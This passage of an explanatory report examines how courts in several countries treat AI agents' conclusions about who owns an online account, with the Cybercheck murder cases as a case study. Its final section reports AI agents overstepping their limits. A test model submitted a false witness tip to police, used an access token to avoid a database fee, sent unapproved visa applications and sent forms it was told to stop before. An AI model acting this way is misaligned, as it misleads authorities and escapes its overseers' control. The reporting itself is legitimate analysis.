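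Some federal appeals courts have been strict about that connection. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors used a profile page on VK, a Russian social network, to link Aliaksandr Zhyltsou to an email address from which someone had sent a forged birth certificate. The page had his name, photograph and employers, and a Skype name that matched the address. The court threw out his conviction because nothing showed that he had created the page, and other people knew the same details. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), another appeals court held that Facebook's certificate could not prove who had written an account's messages, though other evidence in the case did.

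The dog and the workshop are the same kind of evidence as Zhyltsou's profile. Records showing that Tarrant's phone had logged in to coldharbor88 would be far stronger.

Prosecutors could also try to authenticate the agent's conclusion under Rule 901(b)(9), by describing the process behind it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result." The judge only needs to find that a reasonable jury could accept this showing. An authentic report can still be wrong, and the Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability.

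### Experts, hearsay and cross-examination

Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert must convince the judge that the expert's opinion is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied to sufficient facts. An analyst who opened every page the agent cited, looked for other possible owners and reached her own conclusion could meet this standard. She could explain the match to the jury and answer questions about it. An analyst who only repeats the agent's conclusion is not offering an opinion of her own.

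Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question the person who made it, though there are many exceptions. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so in 2015 a federal appeals court held that a map pin Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay. An agent's sentence about Tarrant would probably not be hearsay either, for the same reason.

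The pages behind that sentence may contain hearsay. Tarrant's own posts are not hearsay when prosecutors use them against him, if they can show he wrote them. A neighbor's post that "Owen's shop is under water again" is hearsay if prosecutors offer it to prove the flood. An agent may condense a dozen such remarks into one statement that, formally, no person made. The defense should ask for the original remarks and object to each one separately.

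The Sixth Amendment also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), one laboratory analyst tested suspected drugs, and prosecutors had another testify from the first analyst's notes. The Supreme Court held that an expert may not repeat an absent analyst's statements as the basis for an opinion if the analyst made them for use as evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such statements without repeating them. Most courts so far seem to have decided that the expert may not.

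If a vendor's analyst ran the agent and wrote up the result for Tarrant's trial, prosecutors should therefore expect to call that analyst rather than a colleague. Tarrant can then cross-examine a human witness, but no one can cross-examine the agent about why it picked Tarrant over another boat mechanic with a similar dog.

### The witness who pressed the button

Suppose prosecutors call no expert. The detective testifies that he pasted the posts into the program and read the answer on his screen. He knows nothing about how the model works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply because he offers no expert opinion, and the hearsay rule does not clearly apply because a machine produced the words. A certificate can authenticate the printout.

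Defense lawyers could object under Rule 701, which bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge. A judge could decide that the detective is giving such an opinion secondhand. A judge could also exclude the answer as misleading. But the detective can reply that he is only describing what he saw on the screen, and no rule clearly forbids that. The outcome would depend on whether Tarrant's lawyer objects and how the judge views the testimony.

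The gap matters most when software interprets evidence instead of copying it. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, gave the committee the example of Cellebrite, a program that copies the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert. But if someone feeds that copy into an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom, the tool is doing an expert's work, and Owens wants courts to treat its output as expert work. The same distinction applies to an agent's report, where the saved forum page is a copy and the statement "belongs to Owen Tarrant" is an inference.

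### Proposed Rule 707

The committee tried to close the gap with a new rule. The first version appeared in August 2025 in the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). It would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same standards as expert testimony, as National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains.

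The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) counts more than 70 written comments and two hearings on the rule. Of the 59 comments that arrived by the February deadline, only three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it might cover emails and faxes. Others feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers to leave the expert out.

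On May 7, 2026, the committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before trial, and another also required an expert to testify to the jury. Members preferred the third, which "ordinarily" requires the side offering the evidence to provide an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. This version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, exempts facts that courts already accept without proof, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The changes were large enough to need another round of public comment, but the committee decided not to start one yet.

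The committee planned instead to question technical experts and trial lawyers at a symposium in October. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* dates the committee's fall meeting to October 15. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the symposium was to consider whether the rule and a second draft rule on deepfakes were needed and, if so, how to write them. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described disputes about the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI, and reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the work.

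Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the proposed rule was more than three years from taking effect. Lawyers who present or challenge an agent's report before then will have to use the existing rules.

Draft Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes, would apply if Tarrant claimed that someone had fabricated a coldharbor88 post with AI. He would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree that the post was fabricated. Prosecutors would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

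### How an agent's report would fare

The redrafted Rule 707 takes its four requirements from Rule 702. They are useful even if Rule 707 never takes effect, because a judge applying Rule 702 to an expert's use of an agent will ask much the same questions. In each case, the side offering the evidence has to persuade the judge.

**The evidence must help the jury.** Jurors can compare two photographs of a dog themselves. If the agent only found four pages, prosecutors can show the jury the pages and leave the agent out. The agent's conclusion helps only if it did work that jurors can't do, such as ruling out thousands of other accounts. Saying that the account "belongs to" Tarrant is also vague, because he may have opened it, shared it with a brother, or lost it to someone who guessed his password.

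**An agent's finding must rest on sufficient facts or data.** The judge needs to know which pages the agent read and how many other people it considered, which the agent's log would show. Three matching details are weak evidence that the agent found the right person if it stopped searching as soon as it found them.

**The methods must be reliable.** In its draft note, the committee tells judges to ask whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. The tests on Hacker News users would not help prosecutors much, because those users were probably easier to identify than most people. Prosecutors would need tests on accounts whose owners have as small a public record as Tarrant's, including some owners who left no trace to find.

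Large language models face a further problem, because the draft note advises judges to find a method unproven in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. An expert could overcome this by explaining how the developer trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate. This exception is sensible, since courts accept some methods that work for reasons nobody fully understands. But it makes the choice of test cases decisive, because a vendor that picks easy ones can report a low error rate for almost any agent.

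**The methods must have been applied reliably in this case.** An agent that is usually reliable can still make mistakes in a particular investigation. If the detective's instruction named Tarrant as the suspect, the agent may have just looked for evidence to support that. If coldharbor88 posted at length during the six hours Tarrant spent in surgery, the agent should have reported that too. The draft note also mentions whether others can reproduce or audit the output, which favors police who saved the pages and can show what happened when they ran the agent again.

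On the facts so far, the sentence by itself should fail, probably on the third requirement and possibly on all four. The pages behind it have a good chance of reaching the jury if an analyst who checked them presents them.

### Whether a new rule is needed

The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it argued that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist." Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the department on the committee, said that AI evidence offered without an expert had not yet become a real problem in court, and that judges can already require an expert when they think one is necessary. The department also worries that prosecutors would have to defend many familiar tools that now contain some AI.

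Public defenders dispute the facts. Owens told the committee that federal defenders already see this evidence in their cases. The ACLU also commented that the problem is happening now, especially in criminal trials. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped develop the rule, pointed out that a judge today could admit a program's analysis through an ordinary witness without any check under Rule 702.

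The defenders have the stronger case. The scarcity of published rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because courts don't rule on it when a defense lawyer fails to object or a defendant pleads guilty. State prosecutors have also offered automated OSINT reports in murder trials already, in the Cybercheck cases. The department's concern about familiar tools is more persuasive. A definition that covers any system making "predictions, recommendations or decisions" could include a phone's spelling correction, though the rule would apply only when the output amounts to expert opinion.

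Some opponents of the proposed rule want stricter treatment of AI evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the published text would let in more unreliable testimony. This concern was reasonable because that text described a way to present AI conclusions without an expert. The word "ordinarily" in the new version resolves most of the objection. Other critics wanted standards written for machines instead of borrowed from a rule about human experts. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that the same output would then face different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

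Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The hearsay rule would exclude the same statement if the officer had heard it from a stranger in a bar. Bellin would close this gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his article.

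Under Bellin's proposal, the detective could not repeat the agent's sentence about Tarrant unless an exception applied. The business records exception would fit poorly because courts distrust records made for a trial. The most likely exception is Rule 807, which admits hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and is more useful than other evidence the party could reasonably get. Prosecutors would struggle to meet the second condition if they could get the platform's login records.

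Bellin's change has the advantage that every trial lawyer knows when to object to hearsay. But the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and an agent can't be cross-examined. The committee gave this as a reason why the hearsay rule probably does not fit AI. A judge who applied Rule 807 to an agent would still have to decide whether its methods were reliable, which is the question in Rule 702. The change would therefore stop careless cases quickly but make difficult ones little easier.

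### England and the Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, partly because it was troublesome to meet for ordinary machines, and the older presumption applied instead.

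The UK Post Office prosecutions show the harm that unreliable software evidence can do in court. Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software reported money missing from local Post Office branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people. The Post Office itself brought many of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, over a supposed shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked for records of Horizon's errors but did not get what they needed. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds of others by statute in 2024.

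Defendants had little chance of rebutting the presumption, because they had to produce evidence of faults in a system whose records their accuser controlled. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on replacing it. A reform would have to distinguish programs that store text messages from programs that generate conclusions, or prosecutors would again have to prove that each phone worked before using its messages as evidence.

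Even under the presumption, an agent's report should be hard to get admitted. A program can work as intended and still name the wrong man, so proof that it worked properly is weak evidence about Tarrant. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 adds an obstacle that American law lacks. If a machine's statement depends on information that people supplied, prosecutors can't use it to prove a fact unless they show that the information was accurate. Nearly everything an agent reads on the web comes from people. English prosecutors would therefore have to prove the details about the dog, the workshop and the flood, which would leave little need for the agent's statement.

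English civil courts generally admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it, so an employer suing a former manager could present an agent's report more easily. Experts there face growing pressure to disclose their use of AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that a judge had told expert witnesses to be open about using it, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts.

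### Ontario and continental Europe

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted provisions on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026). The provisions cover civil cases, so they would help an employee whose former company relies on an agent's report but not someone accused of a crime. Ontario's existing statute on electronic records mainly concerns whether a record is intact, and an intact report can still contain a false conclusion.

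In much of continental Europe, few rules exclude evidence in advance. A French criminal court may generally consider any kind of proof and decides according to its *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. German courts also weigh evidence freely, but they must give written reasons, and a higher court can overturn a verdict if the reasoning has gaps. A judge in Hamburg could read the agent's report on Tarrant without first holding a hearing on its reliability, but would then have to explain why it was convincing.

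That freedom has limits. Turkish courts convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to a terrorist organization, relying heavily on intelligence data that listed him as a user of the messaging app ByLock. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that his trial had been unfair, partly because he had no real chance to examine or challenge the raw data. The risk of error was real, since Turkish prosecutors had already acknowledged that the phones of 11,480 people had connected to ByLock's servers without their knowledge.

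In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. It ruled that national courts must disregard evidence gathered in another member state if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a dominant influence on the verdict. This rule could apply to an agent's conclusion that comes without a log. European judges have more freedom than American ones to consider an agent's report, but they can't lawfully convict on it if the defendant has no means to test it.

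### When a finding never reaches the courtroom

Most useful findings will affect a case without anyone offering them as evidence. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply when a judge issues a warrant, a grand jury decides whether to charge someone, or a court sets bail, so an agent's report does not need expert testimony or authentication at these stages.

In Tarrant's case, the detective could describe the matching details in a sworn statement and ask for a warrant for the platform's records. The judge would need probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the records contain evidence of the crime, which is much less than proof. The records might show logins from Tarrant's home internet connection, and a second warrant might then turn up the threats on his phone. At trial, the platform's certified records and the phone would prove the link to Tarrant that the agent had suggested,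 and the jury would never hear about the agent.

This is how police should use a lead, because each step replaces an inference with better evidence. But the detective must be honest with the judge. If he knowingly or recklessly misled the judge about something essential to probable cause, Tarrant can ask a court to exclude what the search found, under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). If the detective says only that "investigation identified Tarrant as the user", the judge won't know to ask how often the agent is wrong. He would be safer saying that an AI agent made the match, which details a person has checked, and what evidence counts against it.

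The new evidence must also be independent of the agent's mistake, as a phone containing drafts of the threats would be. A lineup identification is not independent if the witness picks Tarrant because he resembles the profile picture the agent found. The lineups in Jalil Richardson's case proved so little for the same reason.

Police sometimes deliberately conceal where a lead came from. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from wiretaps and informants and, according to its documents, instructed agents to recreate the trail so that the original source stayed out of court papers. Lawyers call this parallel construction. More often, police just describe the source vaguely. The Washington Post found in 2024 that police who had used facial recognition often failed to tell defendants, and credited identifications to "investigative means"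 or to a witness.

### What prosecutors must disclose

American prosecutors have no general duty to explain how an investigation began. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), they must disclose evidence that favors the defendant and is material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. This includes evidence known only to the police. Federal defendants can also request documents that are material to preparing their defense.

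The agent's log would clearly matter if it named another plausible owner of coldharbor88, or if the agent had rejected Tarrant on its first run. The log is harder to call material if the threats were on his phone, because an unreliable lead does not make the phone less incriminating. Tarrant may still need the log to argue that the search was illegal. Courts disagree about whether *Brady* covers evidence that would help only with that argument.

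Appeals courts have ruled both for and against defendants who were denied information about facial recognition searches. In 2018 a Florida court upheld Willie Lynch's conviction for selling crack cocaine, although prosecutors had not given him the other photographs that the software returned. The judges held that he had not shown that the photographs would have changed the verdict, which is hard to show without seeing them. In 2023 a New Jersey court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, a robbery defendant, information about the software and its error rates before trial. The New Jersey approach suits agents better, because a defendant can't explain why an agent's run matters without knowing what happened in it.

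The problem is worse because about nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, often before their lawyers have received all the evidence. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that, before a plea, prosecutors need not disclose material that could be used to challenge witnesses. Washington State requires agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition, but its law does not cover an agent that works from text. The notice requirement in the redrafted Rule 707 would not help either, because it applies only to someone who offers AI output as evidence.

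England's disclosure duty is wider on paper. Police must keep relevant material and list what they do not plan to use, and prosecutors must disclose anything that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defense. An agent's log belongs on that list, but an officer still has to recognize that it is relevant. The duty did little to protect the Horizon defendants because the prosecution did not look for its own errors.

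A defense lawyer should therefore ask directly whether any software suggested the client's name, which program it was, what instruction it received and whom else it named. Prosecutors should ask the police the same questions before charging anyone. If a vendor ran the agent, the contract should require the vendor to keep the log and hand it over, because prosecutors may otherwise argue that they never had the log and so can't disclose it.

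## Cybercheck in American murder trials

Cybercheck is an automated open-source intelligence product whose reports placed suspects at murder scenes. When defense lawyers in Akron, Ohio, asked to see how it worked, prosecutors replied that only the vendor, a Canadian company called Global Intelligence, had the software. Cybercheck's record in court is the closest thing so far to a test of evidence that a machine gathered by itself.

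### What Global Intelligence sold

Investigators typed the basic details of a case into Cybercheck's web portal. Adam Mosher, the founder of Global Intelligence, testified that the software did the rest without human help. The company said Cybercheck used more than 700 algorithms, and that police needed no warrant because it used only public data.

Mosher explained the method to an Akron jury in 2022, and the Ohio Court of Appeals summarized his testimony in *State v. Black* (2024). Cybercheck first collects a person's email addresses, social media accounts and similar identifiers into a "cyber profile." Smartphone apps constantly try to connect to open wireless networks, and each network has a physical location. If a device linked to the profile tried to connect to a router near the crime scene, Cybercheck places the person there. In another trial, described in *State v. Mahdi* (2023), Mosher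 said the method could locate someone to within about 25 meters. Each report also gave a percentage for its accuracy.

Such a tool would have been very useful to police. Mosher said it worked even on prepaid phones with no registered owner. It cost as little as $309 a case, according to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). Sales staff often offered to run a department's cases for free. In 2022, Akron agreed to pay $25,000 for 50 cases and 40 hours of "real time intelligence," according to an NBC News article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

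Figures for how widely police used Cybercheck differ. Mosher testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches since 2017. A 2023 New York court decision, citing prosecutors, reported nearly 8,000 cases and nearly 300 agencies in 40 states. The difference could be because one case can involve several searches and Mosher may have counted agencies outside the United States, but no independent source has confirmed either set of figures. Wired found only 13 cases in which prosecutors planned to use a Cybercheck report at trial, so most of the searches probably never came before a judge.

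### The wrong date

On the evening of August 2, 2020, two men in Akron opened fire on a couple getting out of a car and killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell, who was still inside. Detectives came to suspect Phillip Mendoza. They obtained his phone's location records from Sprint and served a geofence warrant on Google, but neither placed him at the scene. The investigation stalled for about two years, until Cybercheck produced a three-page report. According to the report, which claimed 93.13% accuracy, Mendoza's cyber profile had contacted two wireless devices near the house shortly after 9 p.m. Prosecutors charged him with murder.

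Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report was about the wrong day. A police employee had apparently entered August 20 instead of August 2. At some point Cybercheck produced a second report with the correct date. Everything else was the same, including the wireless devices, the time of day and the 93.13%.

The typing mistake made the search an accidental test of Cybercheck, which did badly. Global Intelligence stands by both reports and told Wired that it is "not uncommon" to find the same profile and device at one place on different dates. Mendoza could have gone back to the same street, but it is hard to believe that he went at the same time of day, stayed for the same length of time, and got the same accuracy score to two decimal places. More likely, the software ignored the date or someone changed it on the finished report.

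Malarcik asked for a Daubert hearing, at which a judge decides whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear. Prosecutors dropped the Cybercheck evidence two days before the hearing. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years. Cybercheck had produced the same result for a night when there was no shooting, so his plea is not evidence that the software works.

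### Trying to reproduce the results

Mosher testified that there was no need to explain how Cybercheck reached its findings, because a skilled investigator would "come up with the exact same results" from public data. Rob Lee and colleagues at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization where Mosher had taken more than a dozen courses, reviewed several Cybercheck reports for Wired. They thought it highly unlikely that all the information was public. An analyst would have to intercept the signal, or get access to the phone or the network's logs, to find out that a phone had contacted a particular router. Hobbyists publish maps of Wi-Fi routers, but those maps don't record which phones came near them.

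Defense experts also could not find the social media accounts cited in Cybercheck's report on Deshawn Coleman and Eric Farrey, two Akron men charged with murder after a robbery. The report attributed one email address to both men. According to a defense filing, Cybercheck had searched for 21 days, sifted 1.1 petabytes of data (more than a million gigabytes) and placed both men at the scene through a security camera's Wi-Fi. Mosher put the report's accuracy at 98.2%.

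Malarcik says experts who saw some of the code in one case found a couple of hundred lines that searched public websites, much like a Google search. Mosher had described a million lines. He and the company did not answer Wired's questions about this.

Police who followed up Cybercheck's leads often found nothing. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation served a warrant for an email account listed in one report, and the provider replied that the address had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, detectives visited a house where Cybercheck had located a router, but the resident, who had lived there for more than 20 years, had never had a router with that name. In another Aurora case, the detective suspected someone other than the person Cybercheck had named. The company's staff then suggested that the two had driven around together for a gang initiation, although one had repeatedly shot at the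 other's house. An analyst in Mississippi wrote that Cybercheck's information on suspects in a missing-child case was "completely false."

Some results were better. Aurora's police department said Cybercheck had helped in two of its five cases, though neither had led to an arrest. These reports come from a small share of the agencies, and unhappy customers may be more willing to complain, so the reports don't establish an error rate.

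Mosher testified in 2022 that about 2,900 location searches since January 2021 had produced a single mistake. This is hard to reconcile with Cybercheck's own scores. If a score is the chance that a location is right, 2,900 searches at 98.2% should produce about 52 mistakes, and at 93.13% about 199. The scores may measure something else, but the company has never explained how it calculates them. It is also unclear how anyone could have confirmed so many locations, since police who ask where a suspect was years ago usually have no other record of it.

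### The founder's disputed testimony

Juries and judges had to rely heavily on Mosher because he was the only witness who claimed to know how Cybercheck worked. In April 2023 he told a judge in Boulder, Colorado, that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases about child sexual abuse images. Canadian prosecutors later said he had not. In one case the defendant, a relative of Mosher's, had pleaded guilty on the first day of the trial. In the other, the person he named had never faced charges. Boulder prosecutors dropped their case that August without giving a reason in the court filing.

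Mosher also changed his account of whether outside scientists had reviewed the software. According to the defense filing, he testified in two Akron cases that it had never been peer-reviewed. In October 2023 he told a third Akron court that the University of Saskatchewan had reviewed it. When the judge ordered him to produce the study, he sent a 47-page document that names no reviewer and appears to be a user guide for the software. The university had a research contract with Global Intelligence but said it had no part in the document and that the research "was not peer-reviewed."

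Global Intelligence says Mosher felt he had to mention all his involvement with courts, including giving statements. Akron prosecutor Brian Stano called it "more of a lost-in-translation issue." That might explain confusion over what counts as testifying, but not his mention of a trial that never took place. In 2024 the county sheriff's office confirmed that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath. The outcome is unclear.

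### What the courts decided

The best-documented cases ended in very different ways:

| Defendant | What happened to the Cybercheck evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Salah Mahdi, Ohio | The jury heard it, and the defense did not ask for a reliability hearing | 28 years to life, upheld in December 2023 |
| Adarus Black, Ohio | The jury heard it without a defense challenge | 18 years to life, upheld in March 2024 |
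| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | Prosecutors withdrew it before a reliability hearing | Pleaded guilty in August 2024 |
| Sergio Cerna, Texas | Prosecutors withdrew it during a reliability hearing | Life in prison, March 2024 |
| Javion Rankin, Ohio | A judge excluded it, but an appeals court reversed the ruling | Returned to the trial court in September 2024 |
| Demonte and Demetrius Carr, Ohio | A judge excluded it, but an appeals court reversed the ruling | Returned to the trial court in September 2024 |
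| Edward Holley, New York | Police cited it in the criminal complaint | Acquitted in March 2026 |

Prosecutors in Akron's county also withdrew Cybercheck reports in three more cases, involving four men accused of murder.

The two convictions stand because of the other evidence. Police had found a shell casing with DNA matching Mahdi's mother, with whom he lived, and ordinary phone records placed him near the barbershop where the shooting happened. Black had left a party with the driver of the car used in the shooting, and then evaded police for 19 months. In *State v. Black*, the appeals court assumed that Mosher's testimony was improper and held that it had not changed the verdict. Neither ruling approves Cybercheck. Prosecutor Brad Gessner told Wired that Cybercheck's findings had matched the detectives' findings in the cases that went to trial. But the match is reassuring only if Cybercheck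 produced its findings without information about what the detectives thought, which nobody can check.

The two reversals did not approve Cybercheck either. Rankin's trial judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over the software, and excluded the evidence when they did not. She also tried to reproduce the report's results with Google, which the police should have done before relying on it, and included pictures of her searches in the exclusion order. The Ohio Court of Appeals held in *State v. Rankin* (2024) that a judge may not investigate the facts herself.

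In *State v. Carr* (2024), the appeals court objected that the trial judge had moved too quickly by giving prosecutors 48 hours to produce material they did not have and then excluding the evidence. The judge could have held a reliability hearing or postponed the trial so that the defense could subpoena Mosher. In another case, Mosher had offered to spend several days showing defense experts how the algorithms worked, though he refused to send the code even under a court's protective order. The appeals court also raised the possibility that Cybercheck's code is legally available to prosecutors because the company sells only to law enforcement, but it did not decide the question. If another court accepts that argument, prosecutors could no longer avoid disclosure by leaving the records with a vendor.

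In the clearest ruling on reliability, a New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. Cerna's case in Texas was the only one to reach a Daubert hearing. Cybercheck had linked him with 97.25% accuracy to a wireless printer near where police found his ex-girlfriend's burned body. By the time of the hearing, nobody could find the printer. The prosecutor dropped the report before the defense could cross-examine Mosher, and won the case without it.

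Holley's case shows how much a Cybercheck report can matter even if no jury sees it. New York State Police charged him in 2023 with killing his ex-girlfriend, Megan McDonald, twenty years earlier. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that the police cited Cybercheck although local prosecutors had doubts about it. The report supposedly placed his phone at key locations on the night of the murder. But Mosher's method depends on smartphone apps looking for Wi-Fi, and hardly any phones had Wi-Fi in 2003. The special prosecutor told Gomez that she had not relied on the report.

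Holley's first trial ended in April 2025 with a deadlocked jury, and a judge kept him in jail until his retrial (Nandy, 2025, *Edward Holley to remain in jail until October retrial*). The second jury acquitted him after 13 days of deliberation. Jurors cited weak DNA evidence (Nandy, 2026, *Not guilty verdict*), so the acquittal is not a judgment on Cybercheck.

### Where Cybercheck fell short

To identify someone at a crime scene, Cybercheck had to connect a person to an account, the account to a device and the device to a router, and any of these links could be wrong. If each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all three would be right only about 73% of the time (0.9³). A detective can't tell from a single accuracy score which link is weak. In Mendoza's case, nobody outside the company knows why the software attributed the address "ladypimpjuice625@aol.com" to him. Even with a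 properly measured score, a detective would also have to account for the base rate.

Global Intelligence says that its reports are only a starting point, that investigations and prosecutions go ahead only on evidence that agencies have gathered and verified, and that outside analysts reproduce its findings by hand. Some customers did check, which is how the email address and the router came to light. But prosecutors offered the reports to juries as evidence, with Mosher as the expert. When the judge in Rankin's case excluded the report, prosecutors told the appeals court that this had "destroyed" the possibility of an effective prosecution. Ohio requires prosecutors to certify something like this before such an appeal, so the word is partly a formality, but they could not honestly have certified it if the report were only a lead that they had already replaced with better evidence.

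Cybercheck's worst failing was its lack of records. Mosher testified that it keeps only the data it classes as relevant, which it puts in the report. It uses contradictory information, such as signs that an email address belongs to someone else, to calculate the score and then discards it, so prosecutors have none of it to disclose. Mosher said that keeping everything would take "zettabytes of data." A zettabyte is a million petabytes, and the company said its search for Coleman and Farrey went through 1.1 petabytes. Keeping even that much would be expensive, but the few pages or log entries that tied each man to the camera would fit on a memory stick.

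The missing records also hindered the police. A sergeant in South Elgin, Illinois, was looking for Kayla Unbehaun, whose mother was accused of abducting her in 2017, when Kayla was nine. Cybercheck placed the two in Oregon, but the sergeant could not get a search warrant because the report gave no evidence. In 2023 a shop employee in North Carolina recognized the mother from a television show, and police then learned that she and Kayla had lived in Oregon until a few months before. Cybercheck seems to have been right, and the police might have found Kayla sooner if it had saved even one web page as evidence.

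### What carries over to AI agents

Cybercheck is weak evidence of how accurate today's agents are. Police were using it five years before ChatGPT appeared, and nobody outside the company knows whether it has ever contained a language model. Researchers can test an agent on people whose identities they already know, as Lermen and colleagues did. An agent's vendor has no technical excuse for missing records, and a defense expert with a full log could review the material the model processed.

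A more capable model would not solve the problem Lee identified. If no public source records which phones contacted a router, an agent can't find that out by searching public sources. An agent that reports such a contact has either invented it or obtained it from somewhere that may have required a warrant.

The buyers' behavior is the most worrying part of the Cybercheck case for anyone selling or buying agents now. Before using Cybercheck evidence, prosecutors in Akron's county asked the state's cybercrime unit about it. Gessner recalls the unit saying that the technology made sense and that the unit would love to have it. The state later paid $30,000 to try Cybercheck on more than a dozen cases, got few useful leads and decided not to buy again. After withdrawing its Cybercheck reports, Gessner's office began asking other companies whether they could locate people in the same way. An agent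 that writes fluent reports with links to real pages will be easier to sell to such customers than Cybercheck was.

Police forces could protect themselves by deliberately repeating Akron's mistake. Before signing a contract, a force can give the agent some solved cases that never made the news, some with the wrong date and others with the name of an uninvolved person who has agreed to its use. This test doesn't require access to the agent's code. If the agent still places the named person at the scene, the force should not buy it.

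## When an agent reports or publishes on its own initiative

A Cybercheck report reached a jury only if a detective and then a prosecutor chose to use it. An agent that can send email, fill in web forms or post to a website can share its conclusions with outsiders without anyone making that choice. Two agents did something like this in 2026. One sent a false tip to the police, and the other published an attack on a volunteer programmer.

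### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. It wrote as if it were a witness to one of the cases: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site gave no description of the killer. The message also named a street, which the model had taken from the web page, and asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

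Claude was taking part in an automated test run by Anthropic, not investigating the murder. In the test, it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive," but did not prohibit submitting forms.

The police system treated the notification email as spam, so no detective read the tip. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 while reviewing old test records, and stopped the test that day. The police say the company told them on October 7, but Anthropic gives the date as October 8. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) calculates that October 7 was 81 days after the tip. The department called the delay "unacceptable."

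Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other incidents. It attributes most of them to "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That explanation fits some of the other incidents well, such as one in which a model used an access token to query a state database without paying the fee, but it doesn't fit the tip, because nothing on the police site blocked Claude. Anthropic's more specific explanation is that Claude was probably producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, since sending a tip is the obvious example task for a page with a tip form, but an officer who opened the message could not have known that it was an example.

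The case is therefore weak evidence about whether agents will decide to report people to the authorities. It is much better evidence that an agent can give police a false statement without planning to deceive them, and that its developer may not notice for ten weeks. The invented witness named no suspect, but an agent that had spent an hour compiling a file on a real person would have had a name to include.

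*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that an Anthropic test model had also submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. In another test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before sending them, but it sent several because it expected one more confirmation page.

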